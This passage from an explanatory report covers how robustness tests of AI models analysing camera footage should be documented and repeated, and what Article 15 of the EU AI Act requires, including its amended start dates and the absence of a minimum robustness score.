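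Commercial services change, so a report should state the model version, the date, the prompts and the frame settings. Testers should repeat at least the fixed tests on each new version, and probably run a new adaptive round if its makers say they have fixed a weakness.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, a legal category based largely on a system's purpose. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must design these systems for appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Their instructions must list accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The systems should also withstand errors and faults, and providers should guard against attacks, including inputs designed to mislead a model.

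These duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. As the National Law Review explains, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. A model that helps police assess recordings as evidence could fall under the December 2027 date, while one that helps an office manager search camera footage might not be high-risk.

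Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum score. Measurement methods are left to later work, which the Commission must encourage together with benchmarking and measurement bodies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance, and identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. On that reading, a provider who declared only accuracy on clean footage would not address the robustness requirement.
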